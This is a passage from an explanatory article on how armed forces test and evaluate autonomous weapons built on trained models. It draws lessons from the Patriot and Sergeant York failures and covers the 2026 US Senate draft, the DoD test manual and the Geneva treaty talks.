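Congress had created that outside office in 1983. The same law bars full production of a major weapon until the office has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon works in combat. Congress needed an independent source. GAO found in 1985 that the Pentagon's summaries for Congress had omitted or misrepresented operational test results. In one Sergeant York test, the Army planned to drive 4,000 miles and drove fewer than 300. Connor said the summary mentioned only that the test had fewer "events" than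 planned.

The Pentagon's operational test office may soon have more work and less money. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. The test office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could have spread the Israeli data on the Patriot much faster. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. The bill was still a committee draft in the summer, and the final law may differ.

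### Lessons that need changing for learned functions

Traceability helped GAO's auditors explain the Patriot failure at Dhahran. They traced it from the missed Scud to the search area, the clock and the machine instructions that converted the time, then checked the Army's correction by repeating the calculation. If a drone that uses a trained model attacks a combine harvester, engineers can follow the record to the model version, the training images and the labels. If they find no harvesters in the images, they have a plausible explanation, but they can test it only by adding harvesters and retraining, which produces a different model.

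The Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic". A drone can easily store the image and the scores, but the army's only record of the logic would be the weights, or somebody's later explanation of them.

Finding time for regression testing was difficult long before machine learning. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. The Army ran an endurance test only afterwards. Engineers could check the clock correction by arithmetic and focus their tests on the functions that used the clock. The drone's team can't narrow its tests this way after retraining.

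Butler and Finelli's limits on proving very low failure rates still hold, and the dispute over the Sergeant York's sample size is still relevant. The Army's experimentation centre preferred to count 1,200 engagement opportunities rather than 51 trials because the larger number seemed statistically stronger. But opportunities within a trial share a crew, terrain and weather. Each trial had at least 23 opportunities on average, so even a correlation of 0.1 between them would make the 1,200 equivalent to no more than about 370 independent ones.

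The Sergeant York's measured failure rate would normally stay about the same from one week to the next, and engineers could estimate how a repair would affect it. But a rate measured for the drone's recogniser applies only to one set of weights, so an army has to record which version each rate applies to and measure again after retraining.

### Three failure patterns that may be new

The Patriot failure at Dhahran makes it harder to draw a sharp line between older weapons software and learned rules that nobody can inspect. The Patriot's code was readable in principle, yet nobody noticed the clock problem until batteries had run for hours in a war, and the soldiers at Dhahran could no more inspect the software than they could a neural network.

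A perfect inspection would have revealed the Patriot's fault, but it might not reveal the drone's. An engineer could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Patriot's code without launching a missile. The drone's team could inspect the model's weights and interpolate between tests at 500 and 1,000 metres, as the procedure allows, without learning that the model misses most tanks at 750 metres. The team would then pass the drone without having made a mistake, which makes this pattern of failure new. Small decision trees and the ACAS Xu networks are exceptions to this limit on inspection.

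Armies can't inspect the rules that human gunners use either, but the classical procedure for software never covered gunners.

Retraining can change unrelated outputs, and engineers have known about similar faults in conventional software for decades. Correcting a map display, for example, can break the arming rule if both programs use the same part of the computer's memory. A perfect traceability record would include the shared memory, however, so the team would know to retest the arming rule.

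After retraining, no record can identify which tests need to be rerun, so a team that retests only the kinds of scene it added may miss negative flips elsewhere (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong). This problem is new for any procedure that selects tests by tracing the change. Replaying every stored image makes the problem much smaller because it catches the flips among those images, but it doesn't reveal flips in scenes the team never stored.

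High scores from shortcuts are the weakest of the three. If the story about the radar amplifiers is accurate, the Sergeant York scored a hit because its target had a feature that real helicopters lacked. A recogniser that identifies tanks by the sand around them benefits from an unrealistic test in much the same way. Arguably, shortcuts are just the old problem of bad test conditions, and a realistic operational test would expose them.

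That argument holds for many shortcuts. If crews will use the drone over grass and the team tests it over grass, a model that relies on sand will fail. But the team has to know which conditions to vary. The amplifiers' testers had attached the misleading feature themselves, and planners testing a guided bomb know from physics that the colour of the ground hardly matters. No theory gives a complete list of the features a recogniser might use, so a team could vary distance, weather and camouflage as planned, park every tank on the same kind of gravel, and pass a model that had partly learned to recognise gravel. The only new problem is therefore that the misleading feature can be one that nobody chose and that no competent planner had a reason to vary.

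### Is existing practice enough?

One position is that armed forces should follow existing practice properly and add more statistics. The older cases strongly support this, since better use of known methods would probably have prevented all three failures. When GAO recommended changes after the Sergeant York, the Pentagon replied that it already had adequate guidance on assessing technical risk. GAO accepted that new guidance might be unnecessary, but said somebody had to enforce the existing guidance. A new testing method would have the same weakness if officials could waive it whenever a programme fell behind schedule.

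More passes would also improve the statistics for the drone, but they can't reveal a weakness in a condition the team never includes. The position is persuasive for the drone's arming rule but incomplete for its recogniser.

A US National Academies committee took the opposite view in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force. It stated that test processes that had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years were not designed for AI "and consequently fail". It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing, acquiring and sustaining AI. Its evidence included presentations by the service's own test leaders, one of whom said, "We are not classically trained to do this".

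The committee mainly objects to treating testing as a phase that ends. The committee is certain that a deployed model will meet conditions missing from its training data. It wants the Air Force to monitor models in use, record the sensor data when they fail, retrain them, and test each new version on both old and new conditions.

Updating software is difficult in a war. Commercial systems often rely on a fast, constant connection to a data centre, which forward bases may not have. The Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran after its release because the Army had to arrange transport. Modern networks can deliver a file much faster, but an enemy may jam them, and quick updates leave less time for tests.

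Realistic trials with ordinary soldiers and outside judges are still the best way to discover that a weapon doesn't do its job, so it is too sweeping to say that the older testing processes fail. The Department of Defense's operational test manual of December 2024 fits the evidence better. It keeps the traditional questions about whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat, but changes how testers answer them. Because AI-enabled systems take their logic from training data, the manual requires a plan for managing and checking the data as well as the weapon. It also requires the independent test set to grow over time, and testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue after the weapon enters service.

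The manual also tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and that compressing a model to run on another computer may affect the model. These are differences from hand-written software, and the older procedure had no steps for them.

The manual, however, concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would cover the drone's tank recogniser, but not a route planner trained by reward or a language model that ranks command posts. Excluding them is honest, but it leaves the manual without procedures for the systems that are hardest to specify, and the military was already using a language model to prioritise targets in 2026.

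### The case for a ban, and the treaty talks

The third position is that testing can't make some weapons acceptable, however much the methods improve. The gaps in testing are the best argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If nobody can inspect a model's rule, list the features it uses or foresee what an enemy will change, a good test record may not justify sending a weapon that relies on the model into an unfamiliar town without supervision.

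The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would still depend on testing to decide which weapons are unpredictable. The Patriot surprised its users in 1991, although an engineer could have calculated the failure in advance. A learned recogniser's behaviour may be impossible to calculate, yet consistent in a small desert area where the team has tested it thoroughly. A useful treaty would therefore have to define predictability for a weapon in stated conditions, not for a technology as a whole. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, has less of this problem because it doesn't rest on predictability alone.

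States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose rules already include numerical failure limits for scattered landmines. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) reported beforehand that states would deliberate on what could become the basis of an instrument on these weapons. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants such a treaty.

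The conference works by consensus, so one government can block what most others want. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

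The compromise leaves room for a binding protocol later, but any state that opposes one can use the same consensus rule to delay it. Supporters could try to write a treaty elsewhere without the objecting countries. The treaty might set a standard for testing and use among its members, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
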